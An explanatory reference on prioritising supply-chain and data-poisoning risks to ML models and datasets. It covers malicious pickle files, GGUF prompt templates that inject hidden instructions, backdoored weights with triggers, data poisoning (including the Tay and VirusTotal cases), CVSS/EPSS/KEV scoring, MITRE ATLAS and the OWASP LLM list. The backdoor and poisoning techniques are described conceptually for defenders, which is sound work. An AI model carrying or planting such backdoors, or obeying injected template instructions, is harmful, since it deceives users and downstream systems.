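# Prioritising supply-chain and data-poisoning risks in machine learning models and datasets

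## Model files, datasets and how vulnerabilities are ranked

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, rather than from code written by a programmer. Training fits these weights to example data. Training a large model is expensive, so most organisations download a trained model from a public repository such as Hugging Face, then use it unchanged or train it a little further on their own data. They download datasets in the same way.

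A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victim through a component the victim obtained from someone else. That component is usually a code library in ordinary software, but in machine learning it can also be a model artefact, meaning one or more files containing a trained model or its training data. An attacker who tampers with a popular artefact can reach everyone who downloads it, and few of those people can practically inspect the several billion numbers in a model or the several million web pages in a dataset.

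Security teams cannot deal with every finding at once, so they rank them. They usually use a public register of known flaws (CVE), a severity score from 0 to 10 (CVSS), a forecast of how likely a flaw is to be exploited (EPSS) and a government list of flaws that attackers have already used (KEV). All four were designed for flaws in program code. They work about as well for code flaws in machine learning as they do for code flaws elsewhere, but some threats to machine learning are not code flaws. The difference starts with what model files and datasets contain.

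### What a downloaded model contains

A downloaded language model is typically a folder of files. The largest files hold the weights, in arrays called tensors. A configuration file gives the type of network and its dimensions, and a tokenizer file lists the word fragments that the model can read, with a number for each. A prompt template specifies how to combine the system's instructions and the user's messages into the single text that the model receives. Some folders also include Python code for model designs that the standard libraries do not support. A dataset may consist of text, images or tables, or only of web addresses from which the user later downloads the images.

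The loader is the software that opens these files and turns them into a working model. How dangerous it is to open the weights depends largely on their format.

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to disk, and for years it was the normal way to save models in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. A pickle file is a list of instructions that a small interpreter inside Python follows to rebuild the saved object, a process called deserialization. One instruction fetches a function by name from any installed module, and another calls that function with arguments stored in the file. Ordinary files use these two instructions to reconstruct tensors. A malicious file can use them to fetch the function that runs operating-system commands and call it with a command of the attacker's choice. The command runs while the file is being opened, before anyone uses the model, and the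 model may then load and work normally. Python's maintainers warn users never to unpickle data they do not trust. Some loaders restrict the interpreter to a short list of permitted functions, which helps as long as the restriction cannot be bypassed.

Hugging Face developed safetensors to remove this problem. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is raw numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a loader only has to copy numbers into memory. A bug in the code that reads the header could still create a vulnerability, but an attacker would have to find it first, whereas pickle allows code execution by design. Safetensors does not protect against harmful weights, so a model deliberately trained to give false answers can still be stored in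 the format.

GGUF is a file format from the llama.cpp project, which makes software for running language models on ordinary computers. It packs a model's weights, usually rounded to fewer bits to save memory, into one file with the settings, the tokenizer and often the prompt template. The weights are plain data, as in safetensors, but the template is more like a program. It is written in a templating language with conditions and loops, and the loader runs it on every conversation. An attacker can add hidden instructions to each exchange by editing only the template. If the loader runs templates without sandboxing them, a malicious one may also gain access to the rest of the machine.

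### Three routes to harm

An artefact can run code when somebody loads it. The harm is immediate and falls on the machine that opened the file. The code runs with the user's permissions, so the attacker may steal passwords, copy data or install a way to regain access. The model's purpose makes no difference. This is ordinary malware, and the usual defences apply, such as scanning the file, opening it in an isolated environment or choosing a format that cannot carry code.

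A model file can load cleanly and run no foreign code, yet contain weights that make the model give answers that serve an attacker. Changing a model's behaviour by altering its weights or training process is called model poisoning, whether or not anyone touched the data. The changed behaviour may appear all the time, which gives users some chance of noticing it, or it may be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. A model with a backdoor can do well on every standard test because those tests do not contain the trigger. The damage depends on what the model is used for. A false answer may do little harm in a chat window, but the same fault may do serious harm in a model that approves payments or writes production code.

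Data poisoning means deliberately changing training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. A poisoned dataset takes effect only when somebody trains on it, perhaps months later, and does nothing to the computer that stores it. The effects may also differ between models, because they depend on how much other data was in the training mix and what further training followed.

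These routes can combine. If a company unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data and then publishes it, its customers receive compromised weights and have no dataset to examine. Repairs also differ by route. A flaw in a loader can be fixed in a new version, which protects everyone who installs it. Bad weights or data usually can't be patched, so the user has to discard the artefact, find a clean copy if one exists, and retrain or replace whatever came from it.

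### CVE and CWE

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public register that gives each known vulnerability a unique identifier made of a year and a number. Each record contains a short description, the affected product and versions, and links to further information. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, operates the programme, but most identifiers come from several hundred CVE Numbering Authorities. These are software vendors, security firms, open-source projects and national agencies, each allowed to issue identifiers within its own field.

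The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), also from MITRE, is a catalogue of types of mistake. CWE-502, for example, is deserialization of untrusted data, which covers a program that unpickles any file it receives. A CVE record identifies one flaw in one product, while a CWE entry describes a type of flaw, so hundreds of CVEs can share one CWE.

Neither identifier includes a ranking. Severity scores come partly from the numbering authority that issued the CVE and partly from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. NVD analysts add scores, weakness types and lists of affected products to the bare CVE records, a process they call enrichment.

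### How CVSS produces a score

The severity score follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which is owned by FIRST, a US non-profit. Version 3.1 is still widely used, and its formula can be worked through by hand. It has three groups of metrics. Base metrics describe the flaw itself and stay constant over time and across users. Temporal metrics describe things that change, such as whether exploit code exists. Environmental metrics adapt the score to one organisation. Usually only the Base score is published. NIST scores only the Base metrics and provides a calculator for users to score the others themselves.

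There are eight Base metrics. Four describe how hard the attack is, three describe what the attacker gains, and the eighth, Scope, records whether the damage crosses a security boundary into a component under some other authority, as when a program escapes from its sandbox. An analyst picks a value for each metric, and each value has a fixed weight. With Scope unchanged, the weights are these:

| Metric | What it records | Weights |
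|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | Access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction | Whether another person must do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
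| Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability (one value for each) | Loss of secrecy, of trustworthiness and of access | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

The three impact weights combine into an impact sub-score, ISS:

ISS = 1 − [(1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)]

Two further quantities follow, and their sum gives the score:

Impact = 6.42 × ISS

Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

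Base score = Roundup(min(Impact + Exploitability, 10))

Roundup rounds a number up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1 and 4.00 stays 4.0. If Impact is zero, the score is zero. When Scope changes, the calculation uses a different impact formula and multiplies the sum of Impact and Exploitability by 1.08. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives both versions. Scores of 9.0 and above are rated Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 Low.

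A hypothetical flaw in a model loader lets a malicious file run any code. The attacker needs no account, the exploit works every time, and the victim completely loses confidentiality, integrity and availability. ISS is then 1 − 0.44³, or 0.915, and Impact is 5.873. If a user has to open the file on a local machine, Attack Vector is Local, User Interaction is Required, and Exploitability is 1.835. Impact and Exploitability add up to 7.708, which rounds up to 7.8, a High score. If the same loader runs in a web service that automatically opens any uploaded file, Exploitability rises to 3.887 and the score to 9.8, which is Critical. The code is the same, so the two-point difference comes from the deployment the analyst assumed.

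The score for a pure integrity failure is relevant to poisoning. If a flaw causes a total loss of integrity but no other damage, and is as easy as possible to exploit, its ISS is 0.56, its Impact is 3.595 and its Base score is 7.5. This is the highest Base score an integrity-only flaw can receive while Scope is unchanged, so none can be rated Critical, however much depends on the data being right. An organisation can adjust for this with the Environmental metrics, but it has to set them itself. Declaring that integrity matters more than usual multiplies the integrity weight by 1.5 and raises the score to 9.3, while declaring that it matters little halves the weight and lowers the score to 5.7.

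The formula expresses expert opinion as a number and is not based on a theory of loss. According to FIRST's specification, its working group assigned metric values to real vulnerabilities, sorted them into severity bands, and then adjusted the parameters with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche until the formula roughly reproduced the bands, accepting deviations of up to half a point. This gives no reason to treat an 8 as twice as bad as a 4. The scores are also coarse. The eight metrics allow 2,592 combinations but at most 101 different scores, so a great many flaws in any large collection have the same score.

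CVSS 4.0, which NIST's *NVD CVSS v4.0 Official Support* dates to 1 November 2023, addresses some of these complaints. It adds a metric, Attack Requirements, for conditions that must already hold in the target system. It also divides User Interaction into passive, where the victim does something routine, and active, where the victim must take a deliberate step. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* retires Scope, which analysts had applied inconsistently, and replaces it with separate impact ratings for the vulnerable system and for the systems beyond it. This helps in scoring a tampered model that feeds its output to other software, since the harm often occurs in those downstream systems. The Temporal group becomes the Threat group, and a table of expert-ranked metric combinations replaces the equation. New labels show which groups went into a score, such as CVSS-B for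 Base alone and CVSS-BTE for Base, Threat and Environmental together. They were introduced because so many people had been treating the Base score as the whole of CVSS. OWASP, a software-security foundation, has proposed a further adjustment on top of CVSS for AI agents, called AIVSS.

### Severity is not risk

Severity is how bad exploitation would be, while risk also depends on how likely exploitation is in a given setting. FIRST warns in its user guide for version 3.1 that CVSS measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. For example, the Temporal metric for the maturity of exploit code multiplies the score by 0.91 at its lowest value, which applies when nobody has shown how to exploit the flaw. A score of 9.8 therefore falls only to 9.0, which is still Critical.

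The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the missing likelihood. It gives each CVE a probability between 0 and 1, updated daily, that attackers will exploit it within the next 30 days. EPSS is a machine learning model trained on past exploitation. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), its inputs include the vendor, the age of the flaw, words in the description, the CVSS metrics, online mentions and published exploit code. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) also lists sightings from intrusion detectors and from honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attackers. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) describes the third version, which more than 170 experts helped design.

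Version 5 of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, from Empirical Security, the company that trains the model, reports a test of how well each version ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the rest. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking 1.0. On the same data, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633. The company also notes that fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more means fixing over half of all published vulnerabilities, most of which nobody will ever attack.

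EPSS estimates the probability that a vulnerability will be exploited anywhere in the world, so a high score is irrelevant to an organisation that does not run the affected product. It does not estimate impact and, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* notes, does not account for a particular organisation's defences. Many teams use CVSS for impact and EPSS for likelihood, but multiplying the two gives a number with no clear meaning, because CVSS scores only rank flaws and do not measure loss.

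The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set up in 2021, lists CVEs that attackers have already used. A listing is strong evidence of danger, but a CVE's absence is much weaker evidence of safety. In November 2026, VulnCheck, a security firm that keeps its own catalogue, put deliberately vulnerable copies of the medical-records program OpenEMR on the internet. Over 23 days it recorded more than 1,000 attacks against eight CVEs, the first within a day of the firm publishing the flaws. Baines (2026) reported on 4 December, in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, that CISA's catalogue still contained none of the eight.

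KEV is also used to evaluate the other tools. *Ties at the Top* (2026) models an analyst who has time to review only a fixed number of CVEs. It selects them by CVSS or EPSS and counts how many later enter KEV. CVSS scores are coarse, so several hundred flaws may share the score at the cut-off, and the tie-breaking rule then determines which of them the analyst examines. Because KEV has gaps, a method that correctly picked out the OpenEMR flaws would so far have received no credit for them.

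### From scores to decisions

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a numerical score. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, and the answers lead to an action. Nucleus Security's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* lists the usual inputs: whether exploitation is absent, demonstrated or active; whether an attacker can automate it; whether it gives partial or total control; and how far the organisation's mission and people's well-being depend on the system. The actions are Track (keep watching, and fix in the normal cycle), Attend (involve supervisors, and fix sooner than usual) and Act (fix as soon as possible). CISA's own tree also has Track*, for flaws that need closer watching. Two organisations can properly reach different decisions about the same flaw because the last input depends on their circumstances.

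In June 2026 CISA built a version of this tree into an order for US civilian agencies. *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the repair deadline on whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether the CVE is in KEV, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether a successful attack gives total control. If all four are true, the agency must make the repair within three days and check whether an intruder has already got in. Otherwise, according to Securin's summary, the deadline is 14 days, 60 days or the next scheduled upgrade. Agencies must be following these timelines by 7 December 2026.

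The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and noted that the guidance does not cover flaws that attackers exploit before KEV lists them, or flaws that have no patch. CISA states that it publishes its answers on exploitation, automation and control for every CVE, but VulnCheck found such data for only 45.8% of them. Agencies have to work out the rest themselves.

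CISA's question about exposure suits web servers better than machine learning. A researcher's workstation that opens downloaded models is not publicly exposed in CISA's sense, because nobody can reach it from outside, but the researcher can still download a malicious file onto it. A flaw in the software that loads models on that workstation therefore does not qualify for the three-day deadline, even if it meets the other three conditions.

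### More records than analysts can handle

How vulnerabilities are ranked matters more than it did a year ago because many more are being reported. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 18 November that the year's disclosures had exceeded 100,000. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) put the share that attackers exploit at about 1.4%, or about 1,400 in 100,000. If this year's flaws resemble earlier ones, a team that prioritised every flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 or above would have more than 50,000 to address. Even if those included every exploited flaw, fewer than 3% of them would be exploited.

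The 1.4% should be treated with caution. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because published records grew partly as more organisations gained the right to issue CVEs. The count of exploited flaws also varies by source. Zero Day Clock, which pools several catalogues, had 674 new listings for the first eight months of 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counted 141 flaws both disclosed and exploited in the same months, against 127 in the whole of 2025. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported from the same research that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Exploited flaws are a small minority on either count, but their number is growing, and Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI tools to study patches and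 turn them quickly into working exploits.

The rise in reported vulnerabilities has already changed the public data used to rank them. On 15 April, NIST (2026) announced that the NVD would no longer try to enrich every CVE. Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, and still fell behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference on the day of the announcement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). The pace has since increased. Zero Day Clock had 57,883 published records for the first eight months of the year, so if its count and Abdullahi's are comparable, some 42,000 more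 arrived in the next eleven weeks, about as many as NIST's analysts enriched in all of 2025.

NIST now enriches only records that meet certain criteria. MeriTalk (2026) reported that entries in KEV qualify, and the notice also refers to a category of critical software. Other records still enter the database, labelled "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". NIST moved its entire backlog of records from before March 2026, which had been building since early 2024 and contained no KEV entries, into a "Not Scheduled" category. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the numbering authority had already supplied one. Users can request an exception to either rule by email.

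NIST acknowledged in the notice that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. It says it aims to focus on systemic risk, which makes sense for a national database but disadvantages anyone who depends on unusual software. A flaw in a little-known model loader may go unanalysed indefinitely, even if it matters greatly to the few laboratories that use it. Where NIST adds no second score, the score users see often comes from the vendor of the faulty product.

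### Where no CVE exists

This system can at least process a flaw in a loader. Somebody can report it, a numbering authority can issue a CVE, an analyst can score it, EPSS can produce a forecast, and CISA can add it to KEV if attackers use it. The score, the forecast, the KEV listing and the federal deadlines all rely on the CVE identifier. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer group that monitors attacks, defines EPSS as P(exploitation within 30 days | CVE is published), the probability of exploitation within 30 days given that a CVE has been published. A flaw without a CVE therefore has no forecast, and a missing forecast is easy to misread as a low one. SSVC's questions about control and mission would still make sense for a poisoned dataset, but a person would have to answer them from scratch.

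A CVE requires a weakness in a product. A loader that runs commands hidden in a file clearly has one, but it is less clear whether a malicious model file can itself receive a CVE. A dataset in which somebody has altered a few hundred entries fits the CVE register even less well, because the training software reads the data and computes the weights correctly, and no vendor has a faulty version to fix.

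## How MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 classify the threats

A team that finds a suspicious dataset can use two public schemes to name the problem, even if nobody ever issues a CVE for it. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues the methods attackers use against AI systems. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the main risks to software built on large language models (LLMs). Both cover datasets and weights as well as code.

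Neither scheme scores individual findings; OWASP has a separate system, AIVSS, for that. Both can still influence priorities because they can look like rankings of danger. MITRE labels each attack method according to the evidence that attackers use it, and OWASP puts its risks in order.

### Tactics, techniques and case studies

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), release 2026.07, has 16 tactics, each a goal the attacker pursues at one stage of an attack. Initial Access means getting into a system, Execution means running malicious code there, Persistence means keeping a foothold, and Impact means doing the final damage. Fourteen of the tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers any way of querying or inspecting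 a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation such as training a stand-in for the target model.

A technique is a method of achieving such a goal. Each has an identifier, such as AML.T0020 for Training Data Poisoning, and some have sub-techniques, which add a suffix, as in AML.T0018.002. All identifiers share the prefix AML, so it can be dropped. A technique can serve more than one tactic. In one case study, researchers edited a model's weights before publishing it, and MITRE files that step under AI Attack Staging. In another, the altered weights would have been in the victim's own systems, and MITRE files the same technique under Persistence.

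ATLAS case studies divide a real incident or a researchers' exercise into steps and assign each step a tactic and a technique. One covers a December 2022 attack on PyTorch that did not require tampering with any model. Somebody uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, under the name torchtriton, which was also the name of a component of PyTorch's pre-release version. Python's installer gave PyPI priority over PyTorch's own source, so Linux users who installed the pre-release version between 25 and 30 December got the malicious copy. MITRE records three steps. The package arrived through a compromised piece of AI software (Initial Access), gathered login keys, environment variables and the first 1,000 files in the user's home directory (Collection), and sent them out through encrypted DNS queries (Exfiltration).

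The ATLAS catalogue is growing quickly. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with banks, security firms and other companies that contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, many of them about AI agents. MITRE has moved to monthly releases, and two of the entries discussed below, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts and Modify Prompt Construction Logic, date from 31 July 2026. A team that records ATLAS identifiers should therefore record the release as well, since a category that fits an older ticket better may have been added later.

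### The maturity label

MITRE introduced a maturity label for techniques in September 2025. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), it describes "the level of evidence behind the technique's use" and has three values:

- Feasible: researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: a red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, or a similar demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic AI-enabled system.
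- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

Cunningham and Dotter present the maturity filter on the ATLAS website as a way to prioritise emerging and mature threats. The filter separates attacks that criminals have tried from attacks that exist only in papers. But it measures evidence of use, and a well-documented technique can be harmless by itself. Buying consumer hardware, for example, is rated Realized. In one of the supporting cases, two people in China bought cheap phones and used them to deceive the facial recognition system of a tax office in Shanghai, as part of a fraud worth $77 million. A list sorted by maturity would put this technique above tampering with the supply of AI hardware, which is rated only Feasible even though a compromised chip could affect every model that runs on it.

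Like a KEV listing, a Realized label records actual use by attackers. But each KEV listing covers one flaw in one product, so an organisation can check whether it runs that product. A single incident is enough for ATLAS to label a whole method Realized. The label doesn't show how often attackers use the method, whether they still use it, or whether it would work against a particular organisation. A lower label is weak evidence of safety, particularly for attacks designed to stay hidden.

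The label also depends on which case studies MITRE links to an entry. Embed Malware, which means putting malicious code in a model file, is labelled Realized. A newer entry, Machine Compromise: AI Artifacts, covers taking over a whole computer through a model or dataset with embedded malware, and its description gives Python's pickle format as an example. It is labelled only Feasible, even though one ATLAS case study describes malicious pickle models that gave an attacker remote control of any machine that loaded them. The labels differ because MITRE has linked that case study to Embed Malware but not to the newer entry. Anyone who relies on a label should look at the case studies behind it.

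MITRE's case studies can include steps that didn't happen. MITRE classes a 2020 security lapse at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, as an incident. An outside researcher registered an account on a badly configured server and found passwords, source code and 70,000 video samples. MITRE lists damage to the model's integrity as the last step, although no poisoning occurred and MITRE describes only how future releases could have been compromised.

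### Supply-chain compromise in ATLAS

ATLAS divides the tampering discussed in this reference among five main entries. AI Supply Chain Compromise (T0010) covers how a tampered component reaches the victim. It belongs mainly to Initial Access and has six sub-techniques:

| Sub-technique | What the attacker tampers with | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| T0010.000 Hardware | Processors and other devices that run models | Feasible |
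| T0010.001 AI Software | Libraries, frameworks, development tools and their dependencies | Realized |
| T0010.002 Data | Public datasets, or private ones while outside workers label them | Realized |
| T0010.003 Model | Downloaded models, often ones that the victim will train further | Realized |
| T0010.004 Container Registry | Stored software images, which may include models | Demonstrated |
| T0010.005 AI Agent Tool | Tools that let an AI agent use other services or run code | Realized |

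These categories identify the affected component but don't specify what is wrong with it. MITRE notes that malicious data may contain poisoned examples or ordinary malware, and that a malicious model may contain malware or a more specialised attack. Two findings with the same identifier can therefore need different responses. The malware team should handle a dataset that contains a virus, but false labels need someone who understands the training process.

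The evidence for Container Registry comes from an exercise in which researchers searched the internet for registries, the servers where organisations keep packaged software known as images. They found many that anyone could read, and downloaded more than 20,000 images containing 1,453 different AI models. Many of the registries also allowed outsiders to write to them. An attacker could have replaced an image with an altered copy under the same name, and the owner's automated systems might then have installed it. The exercise showed that real systems were vulnerable, which is much stronger evidence than a laboratory result, but it did not show that criminals have exploited the vulnerability.

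Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (T0115) covers an earlier stage, when the attacker puts the tampered component where others will find it. The parent entry is Realized, as are the sub-techniques Models and AI Agent Tools, but the Datasets sub-technique is only Demonstrated. In the exercise supporting Datasets, researchers bought expired web addresses that a large dataset still pointed to. They could have served poisoned images from those addresses, but only counted the requests.

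Two other entries describe ways of winning a victim's trust. In an AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (T0109, Realized), the attacker publishes a harmless component, waits for people to adopt it and then releases a malicious update. In AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation (T0111, Demonstrated), the attacker builds up downloads, favourable ratings and a history of legitimate projects. Both exploit organisations' tendency to examine a component most closely when they first adopt it. A team that lowers the priority of a finding because the publisher is popular may be doing what the attacker intended.

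### Manipulated models and unsafe files

Manipulate AI Model (T0018) describes what the attacker changes. The entry as a whole is Realized, but its four sub-techniques have different labels:

| Sub-technique | What changes | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| T0018.000 Poison AI Model | The weights | Demonstrated |
| T0018.001 Modify AI Model Architecture | The layers or operations that the model consists of | Demonstrated |
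| T0018.002 Embed Malware | The file, which now contains malicious code | Realized |
| T0018.003 Modify Prompt Construction Logic | Templates and settings that assemble the model's input, including those inside GGUF files | Demonstrated |

Only Embed Malware is labelled Realized. A reader who checks only the parent entry would conclude that criminals are known to alter models' behaviour, but the evidence for its label may concern malware carried in a model file. For Poison AI Model, ATLAS lists exercises, including one in which researchers inserted a false fact into a public language model and uploaded the model to Hugging Face.

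The difference in labels has at least two possible explanations. Attackers may prefer malware because it is easier and works whatever the model is for, whereas poisoned weights help them only if somebody uses the model for something they care about. Malware is also easier to discover. An analyst can find the malicious instruction in the file and watch it contact an outside server, while a backdoor in the weights may never be triggered, and if it is, the result may look like an ordinary mistake. Because we can't tell from the labels how much each explanation contributes, they are a reason to deal with malware first but not evidence that poisoned weights are rare.

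Modify AI Model Architecture lies between these two. Researchers from Microsoft Research studied Android apps with built-in models. They built a small network that recognises a visual trigger and attached it to a compiled model, with a rule that replaces the real model's answer with one the attacker chose whenever the trigger appears. The original weights did not change, so checking them alone would not have revealed the attack. The researchers found 54 vulnerable apps on Google Play, including apps for banknote recognition, face authentication and financial services. An attacker would still have needed to get the altered app onto a victim's phone.

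Unsafe AI Artifacts (T0011.000), a sub-technique of User Execution that ATLAS lists as Realized, covers the moment when a tampered file takes effect. This happens when a victim loads a model, starts the software that runs it, or sends it a request. The files covered include models in unsafe formats, tokenizer data, configuration and prompt templates. MITRE specifies that the attacker need not exploit a software vulnerability, because a file can do harm through features that the software supports on purpose. ATLAS can therefore classify a malicious template that a loader handles as designed, even though such a template may not qualify for a CVE entry.

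### What makes data poisoning "Realized"

Training Data Poisoning (T0020) covers adding, removing or changing training examples, altering their labels, and manipulating the feedback a model learns from. MITRE labels it Realized. At least two incidents support that label, but both differ considerably from a tampered dataset on a public hub.

One incident took place on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files and antivirus companies share their results. In 2020 McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual number of reports about one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Somebody had used a tool called metame to generate many variants of a real sample. Their code was 74% to 98% similar, and all had the same compilation time. Many could not run, but several antivirus companies began to classify them as that ransomware. In MITRE's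 account, the variants poisoned the dataset from which machine learning detectors learn to recognise the family.

In this real case, outsiders changed the data that commercial systems rely on. The actor is unknown. The case study contains no measurement of how any detector's accuracy changed, so an analyst could not use it to estimate how much damage such an attack does.

The other incident involved Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from its conversations. Users of the message board 4chan organised a campaign to send it racist and abusive messages, and it began to use similar language towards other people. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. Many of the users relied on a "repeat after me" command, which made Tay repeat whatever they typed. The evidence of poisoning is MITRE's statement that Tay later used such language unprompted, since repeating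 text on command does not involve learning.

In both incidents the attackers sent data to a system that was collecting it from the public. Neither involved an organisation that downloaded a dataset, trained on it and got a model with a hidden backdoor. The closest entry to that scenario is the Datasets sub-technique of Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, which is labelled only Demonstrated. An organisation whose models learn continuously from user data should accept the Realized label. One concerned about a downloaded dataset has less direct evidence and should record the threat as Demonstrated.

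The definitions also overlap. Poison AI Model includes training a model on poisoned data, so a successful data-poisoning attack should count as both techniques. If Tay's model learned from the abuse, attackers have poisoned a model in a real incident, and Poison AI Model could be Realized too, although MITRE's case study classifies that step as Training Data Poisoning. The different labels therefore don't justify ranking a poisoned dataset above a poisoned model.

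### The OWASP entries and their boundary

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications first appeared in 2023. It is narrower than ATLAS, covering only applications built on language models, and its categories are much coarser. Each of its ten entries covers a broad type of risk, with examples, attack scenarios and countermeasures. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026 and links its entries to ATLAS, CWE, NIST's work and a separate OWASP list for AI agents.

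Tampered models and datasets fall mainly under two OWASP entries. In the 2026 edition these are LLM04, Supply Chain, and LLM05, Data and Model Poisoning. In the 2025 edition they were LLM03 and LLM04. Entries are numbered by their position in the list, so "LLM04" meant poisoning in 2025 and means supply chain in 2026. A ticket or report that gives the number without the year is therefore ambiguous.

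The supply-chain entry concerns where a component came from. Its 2025 version covered compromised models, data, tools and other dependencies, as well as problems such as outdated models and unclear licences. The poisoning entry covered the deliberate manipulation of training data or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text) to change what a model does. A poisoned dataset from a public hub fits both entries. An outdated library fits only the supply-chain entry, while an employee's tampering with their company's own training data fits only the poisoning entry because no outside supplier is involved.

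A malicious pickle file also fits both the supply-chain and poisoning categories. It is a supply-chain problem because it is a compromised component. It may leave the model's behaviour unchanged, but the 2025 text of the poisoning entry mentioned malware hidden in pickled models as a related danger. Two careful analysts could therefore file the same kind of attack under different headings. A team that assigns work by OWASP category needs its own rule for such cases, such as classing anything that runs code as supply chain and anything that changes the model's answers as poisoning.

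### How OWASP ranked them

In the 2023 OWASP list, training data poisoning was third and supply chain fifth. In 2025, supply chain rose to third and poisoning, now covering models as well as data, fell to fourth. Each dropped one place in 2026.

OWASP set the 2026 order by combining a vote by practitioners, weighted at three-quarters, with data from 7,714 incidents, weighted at one-quarter. It could assign 6,639 of the incidents (about 86%) to a category, so the remaining 1,075 could not affect the order.

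Suppose each risk has a practitioner vote score and an incident score, both from 0 to 10, and the final score is three-quarters vote and one-quarter incidents. A risk with a vote score of 8 and an incident score of 2 gets 6.5, the same as a risk with 7 and 5, so a one-point lead in the vote cancels out a three-point lead in the incident data. The final order therefore mainly reflects what practitioners worry about, even though OWASP presents the edition as grounded in thousands of real incidents.

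Giving the incidents a small weight makes sense because they include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. When someone tricks a chatbot, the result is on the screen and easy to share, but a backdoor may never be noticed. A ranking based purely on incident counts would place hidden attacks near the bottom simply because they are hidden. The vote can correct for this if practitioners know about dangers that have left no record. But practitioners read the same news as everyone else and may overrate whatever has been in it lately.

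The drop of one place, from third and fourth to fourth and fifth, is hard to interpret because a risk can grow and still fall in the ranking if another overtakes it. The ranking also averages over every kind of LLM application, and exposure varies between them. A company that only calls another firm's model over the internet never loads a model file, while a laboratory that downloads and retrains models every week is constantly exposed to both risks. The laboratory has no reason to give them less attention because of the new ranking.

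### What an advisory database can see

Security advisories, which are public notices about flaws in particular software packages, provide a partial check on these categories. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) ran a keyword search of the advisories GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 and found 295 that mentioned LLM-related components. They sorted the 133 affected packages by hand into those built around language models, those that often support them, such as databases, and those with no real connection.

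From the 260 advisories in the first two groups they drew a random sample of 100. Two of them independently assigned each advisory to one or more entries in OWASP's 2025 list. Their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. They then settled their differences by discussion. The results were as follows, under the 2025 numbering:

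| OWASP 2025 entry | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| LLM03 Supply Chain | 44 |
| LLM06 Excessive Agency | 20 |
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | 18 |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | 17 |
| LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | 17 |
| LLM05 Improper Output Handling | 12 |
| LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | 7 |
| LLM08 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 1 |

The numbers add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories received several labels. No advisory in the sample matched System Prompt Leakage or Misinformation, the two remaining entries.

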